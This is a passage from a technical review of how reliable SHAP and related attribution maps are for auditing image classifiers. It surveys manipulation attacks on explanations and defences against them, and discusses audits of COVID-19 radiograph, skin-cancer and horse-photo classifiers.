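The evidence on medical images is closer to the audits considered here, but much of it concerns explanation methods other than SHAP. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explanation methods in medical imaging, found that layer-wise relevance propagation and Guided Backpropagation were the most vulnerable to noise, with maps that changed by more than 40% after minor alterations. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues made their test more realistic by including a research prototype from a commercial vendor and having two radiologists read 270 pairs of chest radiographs.

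### Which results concern SHAP

Two further studies tested SHAP without trying to deceive anyone. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) compared SHAP and LIME explanations for neighbouring points in an artificial dataset with two features. The explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied significantly within small neighbourhoods for a small neural network. The study also estimated stability on 100 test points from each of several tabular datasets. According to the survey *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, the 2018 study judged SHAP and LIME even less robust than gradient-based methods.

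This seems to conflict with the theory that SHAP values can be stable where the gradient is not. But the theory applies to exact SHAP values, so sampling error may cause some of the instability.

*RoSHAP* (2026) varied the network rather than the images. It computed SHAP values for 576 patches per image in 50 analyses of a vision transformer, each based on a different random resample of the data. Most of the resulting networks classified one picture of a ship correctly, but three randomly chosen SHAP maps of that picture highlighted noticeably different patches. This is a single example, and each map may be correct for its own network. The result still matters for audits because a developer who retrains a classifier cannot assume that the old version's map describes the new one, even if both give the right answer.

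People have also produced misleading SHAP results, mostly for tabular data, by altering the model or the reference data that supply the baselines. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys these attacks.

| Source | SHAP itself | Related methods | Type of data | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | No | Gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Photographs | Image |
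| Dombrowski and colleagues | No | Gradient, Integrated Gradients and four others | Photographs | Image |
| Pesce and colleagues | DeepLIFT SHAP | Gradient, Integrated Gradients | Photographs | Image |
| *RoSHAP* | Yes | None in the image example | Images in ten classes | Network, through retraining |
| *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* | Yes | LIME | Artificial and tabular | Input |
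| Studies in the survey by Baniecki and Biecek | Yes, in several | Many | Mostly tabular for SHAP | Model or reference data |
| Kitłowski and colleagues | No | Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation | Audio | Recording |

Of these experiments, only *EXIAA* deliberately changes SHAP explanations of images. The case against SHAP maps of images therefore depends partly on how well the results of the other experiments apply to them.

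### From gradient methods to SHAP

The results apply best to Deep SHAP, which computes a DeepLIFT map for each baseline image and averages the maps. With only one baseline, it is the same as DeepLIFT. Ghorbani and colleagues used a single average image or colour as their baseline, so their DeepLIFT results should also hold for Deep SHAP with that setting. Averaging over many baselines might make the maps more stable, but *EXIAA* shows that they are still unstable enough to be a problem.

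GradientSHAP also closely resembles Integrated Gradients, which it averages over random baselines. Ghorbani and colleagues found Integrated Gradients the hardest to change of the three methods they tested, but Dombrowski and colleagues still made its maps match an unrelated target. GradientSHAP is probably vulnerable too, though neither study measured how much protection the extra averaging gives.

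KernelSHAP and the partition explainer do not use gradients, and they usually give attributions to whole patches or superpixels. A change that merely moves credit between neighbouring pixels would not affect such a map. But the limits that Lin and colleagues proved for such methods are often too loose to rule out a large effect. None of the three main photograph experiments tested either explainer, so the size of the effect on them remains an open question.

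Results for tabular data carry over to images even less directly. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) explains the difference using binary features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. A binary feature can only be flipped, whereas an image has thousands of pixels that can each change by an invisible amount. The tabular results for altered models rely on SHAP's use of unrealistic inputs, which is also a weakness for images, but success rates measured on loan applicants are weak evidence for what would happen with radiographs.

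The use of photographs is a further limitation. Baniecki and Biecek counted 11 studies of deliberate changes to explanations of image classifiers, and 8 used ImageNet. Chest X-rays, by contrast, have no colour, always show roughly the same anatomy, and may contain a shortcut that covers less than 1% of the image. None of the photograph experiments described here began with a classifier known to rely on such a shortcut and then measured whether a deliberate change removed it from the map. That experiment would be the most useful for auditors, because they could compare a manipulated map with a known right answer.

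### Who could alter the image

Dombrowski and colleagues needed full access to the network, but Pesce and colleagues needed only its predictions and explanations, which they say makes their method far more feasible in practice. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* likewise reports arbitrary changes to the explanations of four networks, using only output scores and explanation maps. Keeping a classifier's weights secret is therefore not enough to protect its explanation maps.

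In an audit, though, access to the network is often not the main obstacle. The developer already has the weights, and an outsider without them must still get an altered image to the classifier. All the experiments that alter images assume that someone can do this, but it may be difficult if the images go straight from the scanner to the hospital's own computers.

The risk therefore depends heavily on who supplies the images. A developer who provides both the test images and their maps could alter the images and may have a motive to do so. If the auditor collects the images independently and submits them directly, the developer has much less opportunity, unless its software changes the images before they reach the classifier. Even then, the developer could have altered the classifier itself, which these image experiments do not cover.

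Someone able to alter a medical image may have reason to change the explanation rather than the diagnosis. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a changed explanation can be especially hard to detect because the predicted label stays the same. This is particularly true in an audit, because the auditor normally knows the correct label for each test image and would notice a wrong prediction, but has no correct map to compare with the one the explanation method produces.

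## Experiments with defences and independent checks

Researchers have tried to protect explanation maps from small changes to the image and from developers who alter the classifier. An auditor can also test the classifier directly, without the map, which may take only a few queries.

### Smoothing the network

Gradient maps are easiest to change where the score has high curvature, so Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the map from a smoother copy of the network. In the copy, the following function replaces the common operation $\max(0,z)$:

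$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1+e^{\beta z}\bigr).$$

The slope of $\max(0,z)$ jumps from 0 to 1 when $z$ passes zero. With $\beta = 1$, the slope of the softplus function rises only from 0.475 at $z=-0.1$ to 0.525 at $z=0.1$, so pushing $z$ across zero helps an attacker much less. The original network still makes the predictions.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well. Lowering $\beta$ recovered the original maps of manipulated images for all six explanation methods they tested. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, had a similar effect. For a single-layer network, they proved that the two remedies give the same gradient map if the noise has a suitable distribution. Smoothing the network takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad takes one of each per noisy copy and typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

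They also attacked the smoothed maps directly, as someone who knew of the defence would. The manipulated maps mostly resembled the attacker's target less, even with changes to the images at least as large, than they did without smoothing.

The main drawback is that the map describes the smoothed copy. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, object that using one network to classify and another to explain defeats the purpose of the explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues also observed that, for small $\beta$, gradient maps become more like those of Guided Backpropagation and similar methods. This is a concern for audits because Guided Backpropagation maps hardly change when random weights replace the trained ones. Some of the added stability may therefore come from the maps depending less on what the network has learned.

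The tests did not include SHAP. GradientSHAP would probably benefit from smoothing because it averages gradients. KernelSHAP has much less to gain because it does not use gradients.

### Averaging several methods

Rieger and Hansen leave the network alone and average the maps from three methods: the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. They first rescale each map so that its pixels add up to 1. If $\hat E$ is the true explanation, $E_j$ is the map from method $j$ and $\bar E$ is the average of $J$ maps, then

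$$\frac1J\sum_{j}\lVert E_j-\hat E\rVert^2=\lVert \bar E-\hat E\rVert^2+\frac1J\sum_{j}\lVert E_j-\bar E\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the typical error of a single method. The averaged map has a smaller error unless all the methods produce the same map. Suppose a text marker should receive half of the attribution and the three maps give it 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The average is 0.5, which is correct. But if an attack pushes all three maps to 0.1, the average is also 0.1 and averaging does not reduce the error. Averaging therefore helps only if the methods make different errors under attack.

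To test this, Rieger and Hansen attacked a VGG-16's explanation maps for 100 ImageNet photographs. Their attacker knew the network's weights, the three methods and their proportions in the average. On average, the attack moved the averaged map less towards the attacker's target than it moved the maps of single methods. This comparison shows only that the averaged map was harder to manipulate than a single method's map, although they call the averaged explanation robust.

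When the attack targeted only Guided Backpropagation, it worked much less well on layer-wise relevance propagation. An auditor could therefore get some protection by keeping the choice of method secret, but only against attacks that alter images. Rieger and Hansen point to earlier work in which attackers changed the network's weights instead, and the manipulation carried over to every explanation method considered.

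They did not test SHAP. Including SHAP in such an average would also lose completeness, because the rescaled maps no longer add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score.

### Training that stabilises explanations

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the classifier during training and teaches it to give the right label anyway. The goal is to find weights $\theta$ that minimise the error on the worst small change $\delta$ to each image $x$ with label $y$:

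$$\min_\theta\; E_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{|\delta_i|\le 8/255}\mathcal L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal L$ measures the error, and no pixel value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps. The formula has no terms for explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026), a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examines whether adding such terms makes explanation maps more stable. The added terms penalise differences between the map of an attacked image and the map that the original classifier gave for the clean image.

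The experiments used ResNet-20 networks, the small CIFAR-10 photographs and Grad-CAM maps. In one, the attacker tried to make the map show a square without changing the prediction. The attacker had full access to each defended network, and Noppel tuned the attack separately for each one. Seven people judged sample maps to set how closely a map had to match the square for the attack to count as successful.

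All three variants of ordinary adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, although they do not use explanations. Adding explanations to the training gave the same result for one variant but mostly failed for the other two. With the simplest variant, the attack then succeeded at least 99% of the time. Two earlier methods designed to stabilise explanations, ATEX and CRC, also failed. CRC penalises differences between the gradients at an image and at a randomly altered copy, but random changes are much milder than the worst change an attacker can find.

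Ordinary adversarial training was also the fastest, at 91 to 96 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with about 600 seconds when the training included explanations and 757 for ATEX. But it reduced accuracy on clean images more than the versions with explanations did. Noppel considers the reasons for its success unclear.

A stable map can still be useless. As Noppel points out, a network that produced the same map for every image would be perfectly stable. Noppel therefore also measured how much the defended network's maps of clean images differed from the original network's. They differed little after ordinary adversarial training, but this does not show that the original maps were right.

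Adversarial training would probably make SHAP maps more stable too, because it tends to make scores change more slowly as the image changes. However, SHAP hides whole regions, which changes pixels by much more than 8 steps, so the benefit could be small. It also offers no protection from a developer who wants a misleading map, because the developer has to carry out the training.

### Realistic masking

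A developer can build a classifier that treats masked images differently from unmasked ones. In a scaffolding attack, a detector sends realistic inputs to the model the developer wants to use, and sends inputs that seem to come from explanation software to a harmless model.

In the original radiograph example, the lung had an attribution of 0.3 and the marker 0.5. Suppose a harmless model now scores every masked image, giving 0.9 if the lung is visible and 0.1 if not. The real model still gives the complete radiograph 0.9. The lung's attribution rises to 0.8 and the marker's falls to 0, although the marker matters as much as before on real radiographs.

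If SHAP filled hidden parts of an image realistically, the detector could not distinguish the filled images from real ones. If the fill matched real data exactly, changing the classifier only on unrealistic images would not change the SHAP values. Anders and colleagues apply the same idea to gradient maps by keeping only the component along the data manifold.

In one example, a bank's model has a weight of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds the tax each applicant pays as an input, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the model without changing any prediction, because this term is zero for every real applicant. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so gender looks unimportant. Projecting the weights onto the manifold removes the added term and gives weights of about 0.9, 0.09 and 0.03 for both versions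 of the model.

Even a bank that knows about the projection cannot change the projected map without changing the score of some realistic input. But the auditor has to know the manifold, which can only be estimated for images. Like the matching fill, the projection can give credit to a pixel that the model ignores. Anders and colleagues report that projected maps were significantly more robust in their experiments, which included image classifiers but not SHAP.

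### Screening the masked samples

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes methods that make the samples more realistic. One of these, Neighborhood SHAP, uses examples similar to the input as its reference data. It weakens the scaffolding attack, but Carmichael and Scheirer consider it unclear whether its values keep the usual properties of SHAP.

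Their own defence keeps SHAP's way of generating samples and discards the suspicious ones. The auditor first collects ordinary inputs and records the labels that the classifier gives them. For each sample that SHAP generates, the software finds the nearest ordinary inputs. It compares their typical distance if they have the same label as the sample, $d_{\text{same}}$, with their typical distance if they have a different one, $d_{\text{other}}$:

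$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}.$$

If the sample's distances are 1 to inputs with the same label and 3 to inputs with the other label, $s$ is 0.75. If the classifier had given the sample the other label, $s$ would be 0.25. Such a low value suggests that the classifier treats the sample differently from similar ordinary inputs. The software replaces samples whose $s$ is too low. The auditor can also compare the values of $s$ for generated and ordinary inputs to decide whether the classifier contains a scaffolding attack.

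Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on three tabular datasets about reoffending, credit and crime. For SHAP, their measure of the difference between generated and ordinary inputs was at most 0 without an attack and at least 0.12 with one, so a threshold between these values caught every attack without false alarms. For LIME, the gap was narrower, from 0.11 to 0.12. On the credit data, the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the features the model used was 0.24 without an attack, 0.12 under attack and 0.27 once screening was added.

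Their attacker did not know which explanation method the auditor used or when the audit took place. A developer who expected the screening might get around it, because it checks only labels, while SHAP usually explains scores. The developer can change the scores of masked images while keeping their labels plausible. Noppel describes attacks on LIME and SHAP that do this.

The screening may also be difficult to apply to images. A radiograph with half its patches hidden is far from every ordinary radiograph, so its distances to them may be of little help in deciding which label it should get.

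| Defence | Tested on SHAP | Tested on images | Attacker who knew of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Dombrowski and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Averaging, Rieger and Hansen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial training, Noppel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Projection, Anders and colleagues | No | Yes | Covered by the theory if the manifold is known |
| Screening, Carmichael and Scheirer | Yes | No | No |

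Only one defence in the table has been tested on SHAP, and it has not been tested on images. It is therefore uncertain how well any of the defences would protect a SHAP map of a radiograph.

### Covering the marker

An auditor who suspects that the classifier relies on the marker can cover it and query the classifier again. In the radiograph example, this edit lowers that image's score from 0.9 to 0.5. If the hospital treats scores above 0.6 as pneumonia, the edit also changes the diagnosis. The test takes two queries and does not depend on an attribution map.

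The classifier might be reacting to the cover instead of the missing marker. To check this, the auditor can cover an equally large area of the background. In the example, the score stays at 0.9, so covering part of the image does not by itself lower the score. Repeating the test with covers of different colours would make this conclusion more reliable.

One radiograph does not show how often the classifier relies on markers, so the auditor should repeat the test on others. Suppose covering the marker makes no difference on 50 randomly chosen radiographs. If covering it made a difference on 6% of all radiographs, the chance of such a result would be $0.94^{50}$, or about 4.5%. The auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 6%. Pasting a marker onto healthy radiographs also helps, because it shows whether the marker can raise the score without any sign of disease.

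If covering a cue does not change the classifier's prediction, that does not prove the classifier ignores the cue. When a radiograph has two markers and either is enough for the prediction, covering one changes nothing. The test is also limited to cues that the auditor suspects and can edit. The grain of a particular scanner, for example, covers the whole image, so there is no single region to hide.

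A developer could defeat this test if the auditor simply covers the marker with a grey rectangle. The scaffolding classifier would detect the rectangle, switch to the harmless model and return 0.9, so the marker would look harmless. The auditor could instead fill the marker's place with matching background, or use pairs of radiographs of the same patient with and without a marker. If these images are indistinguishable from the ones the hospital will submit, the developer cannot make the classifier treat them differently without changing how it behaves in normal use.

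### Evaluating the model many times

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries are enough for a simple version of this question. The auditor wants to know whether the score stays the same when a feature moves by up to $\delta$, or changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range. They assume that the score cannot change faster than a known rate $L$. If it changes by $\varepsilon$ at some point, it must then also differ from its original value over a stretch of width $2\varepsilon/L$ around that point. A test that tries $n$ random values therefore has

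$$\text{Spec}=1,\qquad \text{Sens}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

The specificity is 1 because a score that never changes cannot cause a false alarm. If $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, each query has a 40% chance of finding the change, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. If the largest change is at the edge of the range, only half of the stretch fits inside the range, so a simple random test needs about twice as many queries. Even then, the random test is far better than one based on SHAP values alone, which, by the impossibility theorem, may be no better than guessing.

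The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark that can change independently, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. A random combination has to be close enough in all ten pixels at once, which happens about once in 10,000 tries ($0.4^{10}$). A text marker with hundreds of pixels would require far too many queries to be practical.

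Auditors rarely need to test every combination, though. They can treat the whole marker as one feature and fade it from fully visible to absent, which again needs few queries. This test would miss a classifier that responds only when the marker moves or changes shape. Auditors also seldom know $L$ for a real network, and without it, no finite number of queries can rule out a sudden jump in the score between the tested values.

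### Comparing and recomputing maps

If an auditor still needs a map, computing it with several baselines can expose an unsuitable baseline. In the radiograph example, the marker's attribution was 0.5 with complete removal but 0.1 with a blur that left some of the evidence in place. The disagreement gives the auditor a reason to inspect the masked images, although it does not show which map is right. Agreement between maps is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems, because a scaffolding classifier could recognise the blur as well as the grey rectangle.

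Bilodeau and colleagues found in experiments that Integrated Gradients generally did worse when the baseline set every feature to zero than when it set each feature to its lowest value. They conclude that nobody can know the right baseline in advance without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

Comparing estimators only checks whether the SHAP values were computed accurately. If KernelSHAP and permutation sampling clearly disagree, at least one used too few samples or the software has a fault. If the marker's attribution changes by 0.2 between runs, a value of 0.1 is weak evidence that the marker matters. But both estimators would correctly give the marker 0 for the scaffolding classifier, so comparing them would not detect the scaffolding.

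An auditor with the weights can also recompute the developer's map. This requires the players, the baseline, the number of samples and the random seed, because a different seed can produce a different map even if the software has not been tampered with. Recomputation would expose a developer who had swapped the attributions of the lung and the marker, but not a classifier built so that the correct calculation produces a misleading map. The auditor must also check that the hospital runs the same weights.

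### Cryptographic proofs

Developers often refuse to share their weights. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check an explanation without seeing them. Before answering any queries, the developer publishes a commitment, a short string that reveals nothing about the weights but makes it practically impossible to substitute others later. The developer then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each prediction and explanation. The proof convinces the recipient that the committed weights and the stated method produced the explanation, but reveals nothing else about the weights.

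The system uses LIME, not SHAP. LIME depends on random samples, so a dishonest developer could try many sets of samples and keep the one that gives the most convenient explanation. To prevent this, the developer commits to a secret random number and the recipient later sends another. The sum of the two determines the samples, so neither side can choose them.

LIME also has to find the best-fitting linear formula, which would be slow to do inside a proof. Yadav and colleagues let the developer solve this problem in the normal way and prove only that the solution is close to the best possible. Every such minimisation problem has a companion problem whose value cannot exceed the true minimum. If the value of the developer's solution is close to the companion's value, no other solution can be much better.

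The system was tested on fully connected neural networks and random forests. For the neural networks with standard LIME, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, on a server with 64 processors.

KernelSHAP also fits a weighted linear formula, so a similar proof should be possible. It would be difficult because it would have to cover every classifier score, and KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 scores to converge for an image with 196 patches. A large image network also takes far more computation per score than a small fully connected one. *ZK-Value* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs for Shapley values that measure how much each training example is worth. It uses a direct formula for these values, and no such shortcut exists for the Shapley values of image parts in an arbitrary classifier.

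Even a proof that took little compute would establish only that the developer followed the stated procedure. It would catch the swapped attributions of the lung and marker, but a scaffolding classifier would pass, because its detector and both of its models are part of the committed weights. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can still be problematic when the method runs as specified.

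For an auditor, the commitment to the classifier's weights may be more useful than the proof of the explanation. An auditor might cover the markers on 200 radiographs and be satisfied with the results. If each answer, both in the audit and at the hospital, comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it, the developer cannot switch to a different classifier after the audit.

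## Audits of classifiers built for real use

Unlike planted-flaw benchmarks, classifiers built for real use don't come with a known flaw that an auditor can check explanations against. A suspicious map therefore only suggests a flaw, and the auditor has to test the classifier itself to confirm it. The best-documented audits of this kind examined COVID-19 detectors, skin-cancer classifiers and a classifier of everyday photographs. Only the COVID-19 audit used an explanation method from the SHAP family.

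### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that the positive radiographs in the training data came from one source and the negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of a text marker, predicted the label perfectly. To test whether networks rely on such differences, they trained their own in the same way as the earlier teams. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives a fuller version of the study, which appeared in a journal in 2021.

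The first dataset combined 408 positive radiographs, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The second had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative radiographs, all from one region of Spain. The AUC (also called AUROC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources but only 0.76 on the second dataset. For the network trained on the second dataset, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when it was tested on the first. On images from elsewhere, the first network therefore lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%.

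Nine other architectures, including three that earlier teams had designed for COVID-19, showed a similar drop. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. It is therefore unlikely to be explained by a difference in how the two datasets defined a positive case.

To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, the method behind GradientSHAP, with negative training images as baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm. In one positive radiograph, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

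DeGrave and colleagues write that they chose this method partly because it provably gives credit to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. The claim about important pixels is too strong. A pixel that the classifier uses can still have an attribution of 0, so the maps needed independent support.

The researchers trained one generator network to turn negative radiographs into ones that looked positive, and another to do the reverse. They trained each against a discriminator, a network that classified images as real or generated. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease does, but they also added or removed text markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

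The discriminators were separate from the COVID-19 classifiers, so these images show how the two collections differ, not what a particular classifier uses. The SHAP-type maps describe a particular classifier, but they show only where the evidence is. To connect the two, the researchers gave the generated images to the classifiers, which reliably assigned them the new label. DeGrave concludes that the generators had altered approximately every feature the classifiers used. The result supports a weaker conclusion, that the altered features were enough to switch the label. The classifiers could also have used features that the generators left unchanged but that were too weak to prevent the switch.

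The strongest evidence came from editing real radiographs. The table gives the classifier's output as log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and as the probability $p$ of COVID-19.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive radiograph given the marker of a negative one | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative radiograph given the marker of a positive one | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
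| Negative radiograph with the shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

The researchers repeated each edit 1,000 times with random patches of the same size. No random patch lowered the positive radiograph's output as much as the marker did, and for each of the other two edits, only four random patches had a larger effect. The classifier was therefore not simply reacting to a pasted patch. In terms of probability, though, only the second edit came close to changing an image's diagnosis. The researchers repeated the experiments on a random sample of radiographs and found that the classifiers used both cues throughout the dataset.

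The researchers cropped each radiograph to its central 75% to remove the markers and retrained the network, but it did no better on outside data. DeGrave suggests that the network had many redundant shortcuts and could switch to another. Better data helped more. A network trained on positive and negative radiographs from the same hospitals and period reached an AUC of 0.80 on the first dataset, compared with 0.70 before, with about a twentieth as many training images. Its maps also highlighted the lungs more, although some attention to shortcuts remained.

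Testing a classifier on data from an outside hospital can miss some shortcuts. In both datasets, COVID-19 was more common among the men than the women, and the networks could accurately predict a patient's sex from a radiograph, even one from the other dataset. A classifier could therefore use sex as a cue and still do well on outside data. Maps are poorly suited to finding this cue because it is spread across the whole image. The audit showed that the cue was available, but not how much the classifiers relied on it.

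The maps helped, but only to a limited extent. The way the earlier teams had combined their data raised the suspicion, and the outside test gave the first evidence of a failure. The maps and the generated images then suggested which cues to test.

DeGrave notes that several of the earlier teams had published maps for one to three radiographs, mostly from Grad-CAM, and reported no sign of a shortcut. The team behind COVID-Net, a network designed for the disease, published three maps from another method. When DeGrave and colleagues trained the same architecture on similar data, it performed much worse on outside images, so they suspect that the original had also learned shortcuts. They could not tell whether more maps would have revealed any shortcuts or whether the method would have missed them anyway. They recommend examining maps for a sample of the whole population, but warn that doing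 this rigorously takes a lot of work.

Later work on these datasets relied less on attribution maps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained networks to detect one kind of shortcut each, then tested whether they could separate positive from negative radiographs. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Sharpness affects every part of an image, so an attribution map would probably not have identified it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* looks for problems in the images before training, and *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* trains classifiers to depend less on what surrounds the relevant part of the image.

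### Skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave and a larger team, including Cai, did not use attribution maps in their next audit, which examined classifiers that other people had built. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* tested five classifiers on melanomas and harmless lesions that look like them. Two were consumer smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. ModelDerm was an academic classifier, and a later version of it was approved for use in Europe. DeepDerm reproduced a well-known academic classifier, and the fifth copied the main design choices of a competition winner. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any image-based model for dermatology at the time. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*,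 appeared in December 2023.

For each classifier, the researchers trained a network to produce two altered versions of a photograph, called counterfactuals, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Unlike the generators in the COVID-19 study, these networks learned from the classifier under audit, and their training discouraged changes that did not affect its score. Two dermatologists then examined thousands of pairs in random order, without knowing which image the classifier had scored as malignant. They described the differences in their own words, so they were not limited to a preset list of cues.

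Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. Only ModelDerm used it the other way round, and only on images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument), which its training data did not include. Other cues, including hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint over the whole image, had little medical justification. Darker surrounding skin pushed the classifiers towards "malignant", most noticeably the competition-style classifier, which had trained only on images of light skin. The researchers could not tell whether the generated images showed darker skin or poorer lighting, but either would be a problem for patients with dark skin.

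The auditors could test the pink tint directly because software can change an image's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colours of 20,260 images and recorded each classifier's response. A pinker image made DeepDerm's output more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This confirms one cue, but most of the others have no comparable test, since no existing tool could reliably add, for example, an irregular pigment network without altering something else.

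DeGrave and colleagues suspect that attribution maps would have missed most of these cues. This is plausible, because if one classifier responds to a lesion's colour and another to its texture, correct SHAP maps for both would highlight the lesion, and an auditor would probably be satisfied with both. A tint over the whole image would give a map no specific location to highlight. However, the dermatologists did not examine attribution maps of the same images under the same conditions, so the audit does not measure how much better the counterfactuals were.

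The method also has limits. It finds only differences that the generator can produce and that a dermatologist can notice and describe. How often a cue appeared does not directly measure its importance, because that frequency also depends on how many images the cue is relevant to and how easy it is to see. Training the generators required the full models, whereas KernelSHAP would have needed only their scores. Some developers refused to provide their models, so the audit left out several well-known classifiers.

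### The source tag on horse photographs

The audit that best supports attribution maps used layer-wise relevance propagation rather than SHAP. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns across the image and applies a linear rule to the summary. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

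The network's map of one photograph highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where a source tag named the picture's owner. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. When they removed the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network was almost unaffected. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier detected a horse.

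Nobody had planted this flaw, and the dataset had been in wide use for years. The tests in both directions support the conclusion much more strongly than the map alone could. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out in an image rather than on how informative it is for the task. If that is right, a highlighted watermark is weak evidence that the classifier relies on it until somebody removes the watermark and checks whether the output changes.

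Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a way to examine many maps at once. Their software shrinks each map to a common size and links it to the $k$ maps most similar to it. If $w_{ij}$ is 1 for linked maps and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each map, the software computes the eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W.$$

The number of completely separate groups equals the number of zero eigenvalues. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the software searches for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump. For the horse photographs, this produced four groups: the horse and rider, the tag on upright photographs, the tag on wide photographs, and the hurdles and other surroundings of riding competitions.

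The same analysis exposed a flaw in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two. The network required square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this, a rare documented case of people missing a shortcut despite having the right maps.

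More recent methods also combine many maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up attributions by named region, such as sky or wheel, and reports finding shortcuts that barely affected accuracy. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups images by how a shortcut and the proper evidence contribute to the prediction. In tests on five datasets, including chest X-rays and skin lesions, some small groups contained a large proportion of the classifier's errors, so an auditor could check those groups first. *ICON decomposition* (2026) scores concepts instead of regions, though its test on skin lesions used a planted artefact.

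### SHAP on chest X-rays and eye photographs

In *Mask of Truth*, an audit of chest X-ray classifiers, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used SHAP itself along with a simple test. They trained and tested a DenseNet-121 on 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection that also supplied negative images for the COVID-19 audit. They trained separate versions on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out and on images that showed only the lungs. In some versions they blacked out a whole rectangle around the lungs, because a mask that follows the lungs exactly still reveals their shape.

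The networks did surprisingly well without the lungs. Even with the whole rectangle missing, the AUC was at least 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs). A model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion. Networks trained on full images also did better when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs were visible. A radiology resident looked at 35 cases of disease in images without the lungs and identified two. One of these was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible.

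The researchers then computed each SHAP map from 1,000 scores, with blacked-out regions as the baseline. One map for an enlarged heart highlighted both the heart and a pacemaker. Pacemakers may be more common in patients with this condition, but they do not cause it. The map suggested a specific, understandable shortcut that the masking test had not identified. However, Sourget and colleagues did not report removing pacemakers from the images, so this cue is less certain than the tag on the horses.

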